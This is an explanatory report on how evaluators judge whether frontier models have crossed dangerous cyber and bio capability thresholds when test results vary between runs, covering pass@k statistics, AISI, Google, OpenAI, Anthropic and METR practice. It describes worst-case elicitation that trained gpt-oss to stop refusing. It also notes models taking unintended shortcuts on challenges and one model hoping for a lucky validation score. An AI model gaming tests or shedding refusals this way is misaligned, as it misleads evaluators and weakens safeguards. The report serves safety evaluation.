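# Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold when its test results vary between runs

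## What it means to pass a threshold task only sometimes

AI developers and government institutes test new advanced models for abilities that could do great harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided or helping a novice develop a biological weapon. Many developers have promised to apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of such ability, called a capability threshold. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is difficult because the same model very often succeeds at a task on some tries and fails on others, even under the same conditions.

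The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported such a case in April 2026. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model had ten runs. A run, or attempt, is one complete try at a task, from a fresh start, by an agent, which is a model together with the software that lets it use tools and act step by step. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model completed the attack in three of the ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and no model had completed it before.

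Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps over all ten, two results that give rather different impressions of the same data. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Someone who saw only a typical failed run would have taken Mythos Preview for a modest improvement on the older model, even though it took over the network from end to end in its best runs.

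A month later AISI had a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, and it finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, which the earlier checkpoint had never done (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 13 May 2026). Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took these results to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities. That is at least possible, because the results come from two different versions of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that AISI tested two checkpoints. But ten runs are few enough that luck could account for part of the gap.

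Two completion rates have been reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave two completions in ten attempts, a figure from AISI's first announcement on 30 April. AISI's May post gives three in ten and doesn't mention the change. The later figure comes directly from AISI and is the one to use.

Some tests do give consistent results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two later models finished a harder range in every completed run. But mixed scores are to be expected while models are still becoming capable of a task, which is when a developer has to decide whether they have crossed the threshold.

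### From a threshold to a task

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which had set such thresholds. The safeguards vary in detail but usually include tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Most of the policies also say when the company will hold back a release or stop development because the safeguards are not ready.

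OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model that reaches "High" in some area of risk needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development whether or not anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in July the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and gave each model a set of safeguards.

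Most companies write their thresholds as plain descriptions of what a model can do. In the policies that METR quotes, Anthropic describes an "ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use certain weapons, and OpenAI describes a model that "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Neither description includes a success rate, so it is debatable whether a model that gives such help on one try in three has the ability. One of Meta's threat scenarios comes closer, since it concerns people of low or moderate skill who can "consistently execute" complex laboratory work. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI and Magic lean more on numerical benchmarks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "measurable" risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers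 to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but neither provision sets how often a model must succeed.

Evaluators treat solving a threshold task as evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold. They can't test the threshold directly, because that would mean letting the model attack a real company or help build a real weapon. For this to work, the task has to resemble the threat closely enough, and evaluators need a rule for deciding whether a set of runs counts as "solved" or "not solved".

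The Last Ones, a cyber range, could serve as a threshold task for cyberattacks, but success on it may not carry over to well-defended networks. AISI describes cyber ranges as networks that experts build and seed with weaknesses. They lack the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms that an attacker would meet in a well-protected company. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

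AISI's report does not specify how often a model must complete the range to pass. Its conclusion depends only on the model having finished at least once. AISI uses a much stricter standard to track progress over time. In its May post, it measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time. Succeeding in three or six out of ten attempts would not meet that standard. The two standards serve different purposes, and a developer applying a threshold has to choose between them or find another.

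### Why identical runs differ

The first ten Mythos runs all used the same model, network and budget. The differences between them began with the random sampling that language models use to produce text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so two runs should come out the same.

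*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports running coding agents ten times each through a benchmark of 500 software repairs, and the results varied between runs even at temperature zero. Computers round off long decimals, and the rounding can depend on how the work is split between parallel processors and which other requests share a batch. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Differences in how long a tool takes to respond may add to the variation.

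Lowering the temperature can also change how well a model performs. In that experiment, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore be measuring a weaker agent than the one people will use.

Small differences matter because an agent's task is long, and the input to each step includes everything the model has written and its tools have returned so far. A different word leads to a different command, which returns different information, which leads the model to a different plan. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that pairs of runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies.

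If each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability q, and one failure ends the run, the chance of finishing is q multiplied by itself 32 times. An agent then needs a q of about 96.3% to finish 30% of runs, and about 98.4% to finish 60%. A gain of about two percentage points on each step doubles the share of complete runs, so a model can go from failing most runs to finishing most of them with little visible change in its skill at any one step. This calculation is too simple, partly because it ignores that an agent can go back and recover from a mistake. It also implies that an agent finishing 30% of the time would get through about 18 steps on average, whereas Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that the hard steps are concentrated later in the task.

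Other failures have less to do with chance, because the run stops when its budget is gone. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget, and they want evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets instead of at one.

A single run can also include many attempts. In their experiments on benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they let an agent submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs the software told it after each submission whether the answer was right. Each of these is still one run by the definition above, because the agent started fresh only once. Since the number of runs doesn't measure effort, a result of "three in ten" means little without the budget and rules for each run.

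### Three ways to count the same runs

The pass rate is the probability, p, that a single run succeeds. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by dividing the number of successes by the number of runs, and they call this estimate a pass rate too. The estimate on The Last Ones is 30% for the first Mythos checkpoint and 60% for the second, though ten runs give only a rough idea of the true rate.

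Two other measures build on p. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k of them do. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances of the next, both follow in a line. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and in every other case there is at least one success:

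pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model that passes a task on 30% of runs has a 65.7% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.7³) and a 2.7% chance of passing all three (0.3³). Someone who asks whether the model can do the task at all, given three tries, will think it probably can, while someone who needs it to work every time will think it close to useless. Three runs will give a mix of passes and failures 63% of the time, and the evaluator will have to decide how to interpret them.

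| Pass rate (one run) | At least one of 3 | All 3 | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 65.1% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 2.7% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | over 99.99% | 34.9% |

A model that passes a task 10% of the time has almost the same chance of at least one success in ten attempts as a model that passes 30% of the time has in three. Changing the number of attempts counted can therefore affect a score as much as a threefold change in the model's pass rate. With ten attempts, a model with a 30% pass rate is almost as likely to succeed at least once as a model with a 90% pass rate, and both have less than a 50% chance of succeeding on all ten.

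These formulas take p as known. An evaluator who knows only that c of m runs succeeded can use the versions that Bjarnason and colleagues give, which are based on picking k of the recorded runs at random. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), and that of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For three successes in ten runs and k = 3, the estimates are 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%, and 1/120, or 0.8%. They differ from the earlier figures of 65.7% and 2.7% because those were based on a true rate of exactly 30%. The count-based estimates don't assume a particular rate, and their averages over many repeats of the ten-run test would match the true values.

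A single pass rate for a test with many tasks can be misleading. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per run on average. If every task had that same pass rate, the agent would solve 87.9% of them at least once in five runs and 0.5% of them all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent could solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so further attempts helped much less than the formula predicts. The formulas apply to one task at a time, and an average over the whole suite can fail to show that the model solves a single dangerous task every time.

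### Two errors and four views

A verdict on a threshold can be wrong in two ways: a false alarm is judging that a model has crossed the threshold when it hasn't, and a miss is the reverse. False alarms hurt users as well as the company's sales. Axios reported that, in the spring of 2026, Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 40 organisations, and OpenAI kept the versions of its models with fewer guardrails for vetted cyber defenders. Such limits may be worth having if the danger is real, but otherwise they keep a useful tool from people who defend networks.

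If testers miss that a model has crossed a threshold, its developer may release a dangerous model without the protections it needs. The harm is hardest to undo when the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to be published. CAISI (2026) reported that the model scored well below the leading models on The Last Ones and other cyber tests.

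Whether a test risks a miss or a false alarm can depend on what the threshold is supposed to mean. Suppose a model's true pass rate on a threshold task is 5%, and an evaluator runs the task ten times and counts any success as a pass. The model will pass about 40% of the time. If an ability that works one time in twenty is dangerous, the evaluator has about a 60% chance of missing it. If it isn't dangerous, the evaluator has about a 40% chance of raising a false alarm. More runs would give a better estimate of the pass rate, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether 5% is high enough to cross the threshold.

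People who have to make this judgement tend to hold one of four views. Some think one success is enough, because it shows that the model can do the task and an attacker may need only one. Others would go by the usual success rate, because they think a threat comes from what a model does reliably and that a lucky run is weak evidence. A more cautious group would require the developer to apply the safeguards unless the tests show with enough confidence that the model lacks the capability. Others think that no single score should decide, and that people should weigh the number of successful runs alongside what else they know about the model.

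## The view that one success is enough

The simplest way to handle mixed results is to count a task as solved if any run succeeds. People who favour this rule think a success is stronger evidence than a failure. An agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as making an unlucky early choice or running out of budget, but it is hard to finish a long task without the ability to do it. AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview rested on the three complete runs, and the seven failures did not weaken it. If the true pass rate was 30%, a single run would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability.

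People who misuse a model can also pick which of its runs to use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, points out that attackers could have a model retry until it succeeds. At a pass rate of 5%, an attacker would need 20 runs per success on average, and the failures might use up little more than computing time. The model's average result would then understate what the attacker can get from it.

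Testers also have less time than users to find the prompts and tools that get the most from a model, and many more people can look for them after release. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could obtain. On this view, a developer who finds a few successes and then averages them with the failures understates the danger both by testing too little and by discounting those successes.

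### How Google counts attempts

Google applies the one-success rule to its cyber tests. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Google gives the agent between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and considers the challenge solved "if at least one of those attempts succeeds in capturing the flag".

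Google gave newer Gemini models more attempts at each challenge to get a clearer signal on difficult tasks that they seldom solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro had 10 to 30 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, 2.5 Pro had 100, and a variant called 2.5 Deep Think had 50 at the hard challenges and 32 to 46 at the easier ones. Gemini 3 Pro had 75, fewer than 2.5 Flash or 2.5 Pro.

The set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each challenge tests a single step of an attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved six. Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, so extra attempts can't explain its lead over them. But Google let it take more steps per attempt than earlier models, which had 40, and gave it more tools, including web search, so Google warns against a strict comparison. Google prioritized measuring the newest model as accurately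 as possible because older models are further from its thresholds.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which was enough to trigger an early warning. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and decided that the model had not reached the capability threshold. They had preliminary results from 13 newer challenges, each of which simulates a whole attack, and the model had not solved any of those from start to finish. Solving none is quite informative when a single success is enough to count a challenge as solved. If Google also allowed 75 attempts at each new challenge, a model with a 5% pass rate on one of them would have had only about a 2% chance of failing every time.

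The rule is less suited to Google's aim of estimating how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs on average. A challenge the model solves once in 75 attempts counts the same as one it solves every time, though an attacker would need far more runs to solve the first.

Google uses a related method to test whether a model could automate AI research. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, scores each run on a scale rather than as a pass or fail. The agent gets 16 attempts of two hours each, and on most tasks Google counts only the best one. Google estimates that best score by repeatedly drawing 16 runs at random from 24 recorded ones and taking the highest score in each draw. On one task the agent can't see its scores, so it couldn't have picked out its best attempt, and Google uses the average instead.

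That exception matters for the argument about retries, because an attacker can keep the best result only if they can tell which one it is. A hacker will usually know whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with 16 different versions of a laboratory procedure may have no way to tell which is right without trying them all.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI looked for the worst case before releasing gpt-oss in 2025 because it was going to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to do what an attacker would do with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

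The researchers first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing dangerous requests, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards answers the trainer wants. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero. They then trained the model further in biology, using expert questions and teaching it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and college level. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and also tested the model on five cyber ranges.

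The cyber tests used pass@12, so a model got credit for a task if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Even so, the extra training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

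In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of this finding.

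Wallace and colleagues think a model that does well in the cyber tests may still fall short of High, but one that does badly probably lacks skills it would need for an autonomous attack. Google's experts interpret results from their two sets of challenges in much the same way. Both developers count successes generously so that a poor score will be reassuring. This is a more modest use of the rule than treating one success as proof that a model has crossed the threshold.

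The study also estimated how far retries alone could take gpt-oss. The usual formula for pass@k assumes independent runs, but a model that fails a task once may be likely to fail it again in the same way. The researchers fitted a version with an extra term, α:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When α is smaller, each further attempt adds less. At an α of 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones. According to the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

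That figure is an extrapolation, and the researchers call their method naive. It uses one value of p for challenges of very different difficulty, so α may partly reflect differences in difficulty rather than any link between attempts. The researchers thought a well-resourced attacker working in private might be able to make 367 attempts, but that needing so many would deter an attacker trying to stay undetected on a live system.

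### More attempts and better elicitation

A worst-case test can look for a model's best performance in two ways. It can run the same agent more times and take the best result, or it can use better elicitation, which raises the pass rate by improving the agent through retraining, better tools or clearer instructions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what a determined user could get it to do. More runs will not close this gap if the agent is poorly set up.

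In the gpt-oss study, one biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, so taking the best of 12 attempts would also have given zero. After retraining, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, removing refusals gained nothing because the original model never refused, and the retrained model made little use of the browser. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. The model had already been trained extensively as an agent before the study, which may be why more training on hacking challenges helped so little.

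Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computation within a single answer or run. On multiple-choice biology questions, they had the model answer many times and took the most common answer, which brought no improvement. In the hacking challenges, they had it propose several next steps and choose the best one, which helped only slightly. Both methods rely on the model, or a vote among its answers, to identify the right option. Under pass@12, the flag shows which attempt worked, so pass@12 describes an attacker only if the attacker has an equally good way to check.

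Better elicitation can raise the chance of a success as much as many extra attempts would. A model with a 5% pass rate has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 independent runs. If better tools raise its pass rate to 20%, that chance rises to 93%, which the original agent would need about 52 runs to match. An evaluator who reports pass@12 for a poorly equipped agent may therefore greatly understate what a user with better tools could achieve in only a few attempts.

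OpenAI's study did not search exhaustively in either direction. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic. They also suggest that an attacker might make the model more capable by adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. They did not retrain the rival open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

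### The number of runs changes the verdict

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 16 independent runs at a threshold task and passes the model if any run succeeds. A model that solves the task in 1% of runs will pass the test 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). A model that solves it in 5% of runs will pass 56% of the time, and one that solves it in 20% of runs will pass 97% of the time.

The one-success rule has no stated pass rate, but the number of runs implies one. A model has an even chance of succeeding at least once in k runs when its pass rate per run is 1 − 0.5^(1/k), which is 4.2% for 16 runs. For large k, this rate is roughly 0.69/k, so doubling the number of runs roughly halves it.

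Testers have allowed very different numbers of runs. AISI, which set no pass mark, gave Mythos Preview ten runs. OpenAI credited gpt-oss with its best result from 12 runs, but it does not score every cyber test that way. Its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex uses three scoring rules. Google's run counts go up to 200. The table applies the one-success rule to each number of runs, assuming the runs are independent.

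| Model tested | Runs per task | Chance that a model with a 1% pass rate passes | Pass rate that gives an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 10 | 10% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss | 12 | 11% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% | 0.3% |

A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries would usually fail with the 12 attempts that OpenAI allowed, but would pass slightly more often than not with the 75 that Google gave Gemini 3 Pro. "Solved" can therefore mean quite different things in two safety reports, even when both use the same rule. The table can't show which developer is stricter overall, because the tasks and budgets also differed.

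The number of tasks matters as well. A model with a 1% pass rate on each of 12 tasks has about an 85% chance of solving at least one if it gets 16 runs at each. If a single solved task were enough for a verdict, a developer who tested more widely would be more likely to find that its model had crossed the threshold, and one who wanted to avoid that finding could test less. Evaluators who use the rule should therefore fix the number of runs and tasks beforehand and report every model version they tried.

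### Objections and replies

Critics of the rule point out that any model with a pass rate above zero will eventually succeed if it is tested enough times. The result may then depend more on the tester's budget than on how dangerous the model is. The natural reply is to set k, the number of attempts, to what a real attacker could make, so that any success in testing is one the attacker could also have had.

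More attempts also don't seem to be enough for every task. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 whole-attack challenges, and gpt-oss never finished a cyber range without hints. Bjarnason and colleagues found tasks that their coding agents almost never solved. OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula that approaches 100% as attempts increase, which amounts to assuming that enough attempts would solve any task. They chose it partly for that reason, and nothing in their data shows that gpt-oss would ever solve the hardest challenges.

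Still, this reply works only if somebody has justified k. Google explains its numbers by saying that more attempts give a better signal on rare successes. That is a good reason to run more of them, but it doesn't show that a success on the 75th attempt is dangerous.

The one success may also not be genuine. The agent may have found a route that the test's designers didn't intend, or the software that checks the answers may have made a mistake. The one-success rule is unusually sensitive to such faults. If the checker wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred, a model with no ability would have a 53% chance of passing a task at least once in 75 attempts, whereas the same fault would add only about one percentage point to its average pass rate.

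The best remedy is for people to read the successful runs, which is easy when there are few of them. Google did this for Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model had used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 hard challenges it solved. Its experts judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way, so they counted both. That was a cautious choice, but for those two challenges it relied on expert opinion instead of an observed success. Without them, the score would have been nine out of 12, still well above the older models' six.

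OpenAI's researchers tried to prevent false successes in advance. They blocked websites that contained solutions to the challenges, along with any page that gave the flag, and saw no cheating through the browser. A run that succeeds by an unintended route can still count, because real attackers also get in by unexpected routes. The success is misleading only if the shortcut exists because the test is artificial.

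Best-of scoring has a similar weakness when the scores are noisy. In one RE-Bench run, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that it had time for one more scoring attempt, to "perhaps get a lucky low validation loss" (a measure of error). If the scores of 16 runs differ only by chance and are normally distributed, the highest will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so taking it makes the model look better than it is. The highest-scoring result is then no better than the others, so the usual defence of best-of scoring, that an attacker can keep the best result, doesn't apply.

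Even a genuine success may not carry over to other targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that one way a model can reach the company's Critical threshold is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. One lucky run against one system would fall well short of that. A defender of the rule could require at least one success on each of several different targets, which would test breadth while still allowing retries. Google does something similar when it reports how many of its 12 hard challenges a model has solved.

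A model that can complete each stage of an attack in some runs may still be unable to complete them all in one run. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model has a 10% chance of completing each. If the stages are separate tasks with 75 attempts each, the model is almost certain to solve all four. If it has to complete them in a single run, its chance is 0.01% per run, or about 0.7% over 75 runs. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit this pattern. It solved 11 of 12 single-step challenges and none of the 13 whole attacks, although the whole attacks are newer challenges and their individual steps may also be harder.

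An attacker might get round this by saving their progress after each stage and retrying only the next one. They would then need about ten attempts per stage, or 40 in all, instead of 10,000 complete runs. Against a real target, this would work only if nobody noticed the failed attempts and shut the attacker out.

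## The view that the usual success rate should decide

The average rule compares a model's mean pass rate with a set level. People who favour it read many capability thresholds as descriptions of dependable work, so they think an agent that succeeds in one run out of twenty lacks the capability. They have in mind uses where the agent must succeed nearly every time, such as an attack in which failed attempts would raise the alarm, or work that a company leaves to an agent without supervision. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), for example, sets the High threshold for AI self-improvement at the level of a capable mid-career research engineer, who would be expected to finish far more than one assignment in twenty.

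Reliability matters most when tasks build on one another. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row and nobody repairs a failure. An agent with an 80% pass rate on each task will finish 11% of such projects, and an agent with a 98% pass rate will finish 82%. A tester who gave both agents 16 tries at each task and counted the task as passed if any try succeeded would see no difference between them.

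The average is also a better measurement. Extra runs make it more precise but don't push it up, and a rare faulty success hardly changes it. But somebody has to choose the level that the average must reach, and the companies' thresholds rarely specify one.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.2-Codex

In December 2025 OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for long coding jobs, was below its High threshold in cybersecurity because its performance was not consistent enough. It was the most capable model at cybersecurity that OpenAI had released, and it had the best score so far on the professional hacking challenges.

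OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI looked at past incidents in which either route had led to severe harm and found that each had required the skills to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently. Consistency lets an attacker do damage on a larger scale or avoid discovery.

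OpenAI used three tests for these skills and scored each by a different rule. It ran the model 16 times on each professional hacking challenge and reported pass@12. On CVE-Bench, a public set of tasks about real flaws in web applications, it reported pass@1, the plain pass rate, over three runs. It counted a cyber-range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 runs succeeded. The last column of the table shows the result under each rule for a task that a model solves in one run out of 16.

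| Test | Runs per task | Scoring rule | Credit for one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | 16 | pass@12 | 75% |
| CVE-Bench | 3 | pass@1 | 6% |
| Cyber-range scenarios | 16 | at least one success | 100% |

The 75% comes from the standard estimate, 1 − C(15, 12)/C(16, 12). The 6% is hypothetical, since three runs of a single task can't produce a score between 0% and 33%.

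OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test consistency, running 34 of its 40 tasks without showing the model the applications' source code or telling it what the flaw was. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so a model fit for large-scale operations ought to find them nearly every time. An attacker who has to keep trying also spends more and is easier to catch, because some defences are designed to detect repeated attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly better than its predecessor, but OpenAI wrote that High "requires sustained consistency in cyber operations" and that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with it.

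Three runs per task give only a rough average. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company calculates the confidence interval for pass@1 by resampling the recorded attempts at each problem, and warns that the interval can be too narrow. If a model fails a problem in all three runs, every resample contains only failures, so that problem adds nothing to the interval's width. But a model with a 20% chance of solving the problem would fail all three runs about half the time.

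OpenAI treats excellent results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because none of the tests reproduces a well-defended target. OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, made the final decision. The card gives no pass rate that would count as consistent, so an outsider can't check the decision against the scores.

Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, ran each of its challenges several times and reported averages. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 80% of the time at finding and exploiting flaws, 79% in simulated network attacks and 49% at evading detection. OpenAI did not say what success rate counts as consistent, so it is unclear whether 80% does. Irregular's other result supports OpenAI's verdict more clearly. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and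 carry out multi-stage attacks, so it falls short under both the average rule and the one-success rule.

In the earlier card, OpenAI had given the GPT-5.2 models no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity, but in the GPT-5.2-Codex card it predicted that its models would soon cross that threshold. By July 2026 it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

### Cyber-range results without success counts

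OpenAI's results on its 11 cyber-range scenarios are poorly suited to a decision about consistency, because the scoring rule doesn't take consistency into account. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also scored higher than both newer ones.

| Scenario | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scenarios | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Financial Capital | Pass | Fail | Fail |
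| HTTPS Oracle | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Leaked Token | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Medium Command and Control | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Share of scenarios passed | 81.8% | 63.6% | 72.7% |

GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve Leaked Token, but in a way the designers hadn't intended. Without that success, it would have tied with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The newer models may have lost some skill, but chance could produce the same pattern. If two models each have a 5% pass rate on a scenario, each has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 runs. The chance that one passes and the other fails is therefore 2 × 0.56 × 0.44, or 49%. At a pass rate of 30%, the two would disagree less than 1% of the time, so the problem is confined to tasks that a model seldom solves, which are also the tasks on which a threshold decision is hardest.

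Both GPT-5.2 models failed the same two scenarios, which is a slight hint of a real change, since one is a version of the other. The number of successes would be much more informative. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved Financial Capital in all 16 runs and its successors in none, they have lost a skill. If it solved the scenario only once, the difference is almost no evidence of a change. OpenAI already has those counts, and publishing them would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

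### Anthropic's average over ten runs

One of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability uses the usual success rate on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs. Each of these problems would take a human engineer more than an hour. The cutoff is a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 21 of the 45 problems, just under half, according to its November 2025 system card. Passing the cutoff would have been a sign that the model was approaching Anthropic's threshold for AI research, but would not have settled whether it had crossed that threshold.

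When a model scores this close to the threshold, averaging over several runs makes it much less likely to cross by luck. Suppose the model had a 47% chance of solving each problem. It would solve 23 or more in about a third of single runs, but its average over ten runs would exceed 22.5 only about 7% of the time.

Anthropic doesn't average the runs on every test. On a task where the model tries to make low-level code run faster, Anthropic has compared the best speed-up from any run with the task's threshold. That makes sense when a user can time each version and keep the fastest.

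### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Anthropic's 50% is one possible level, and METR's time horizons show how much the choice matters. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80%. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before scoring them.

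METR then fits a curve for each model. If t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At 80% success, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. If a developer had set a threshold at tasks that take a person a full working day, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it at 50% success but fallen far short at 80%.

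Requiring a higher success rate also delays the point at which a developer judges the threshold crossed. A METR researcher who helped write the original paper estimates that time horizons double every six or seven months over the long run. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of more than three doublings. On that trend, a developer who required 80% would judge the threshold crossed about 20 months to two years later than one who required 50%.

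A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those, whatever its average success rate.

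In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The measure is particularly unstable in this range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises more steadily outside that range. A small gain in ability could therefore move a model's 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

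### How uncertain the horizons are

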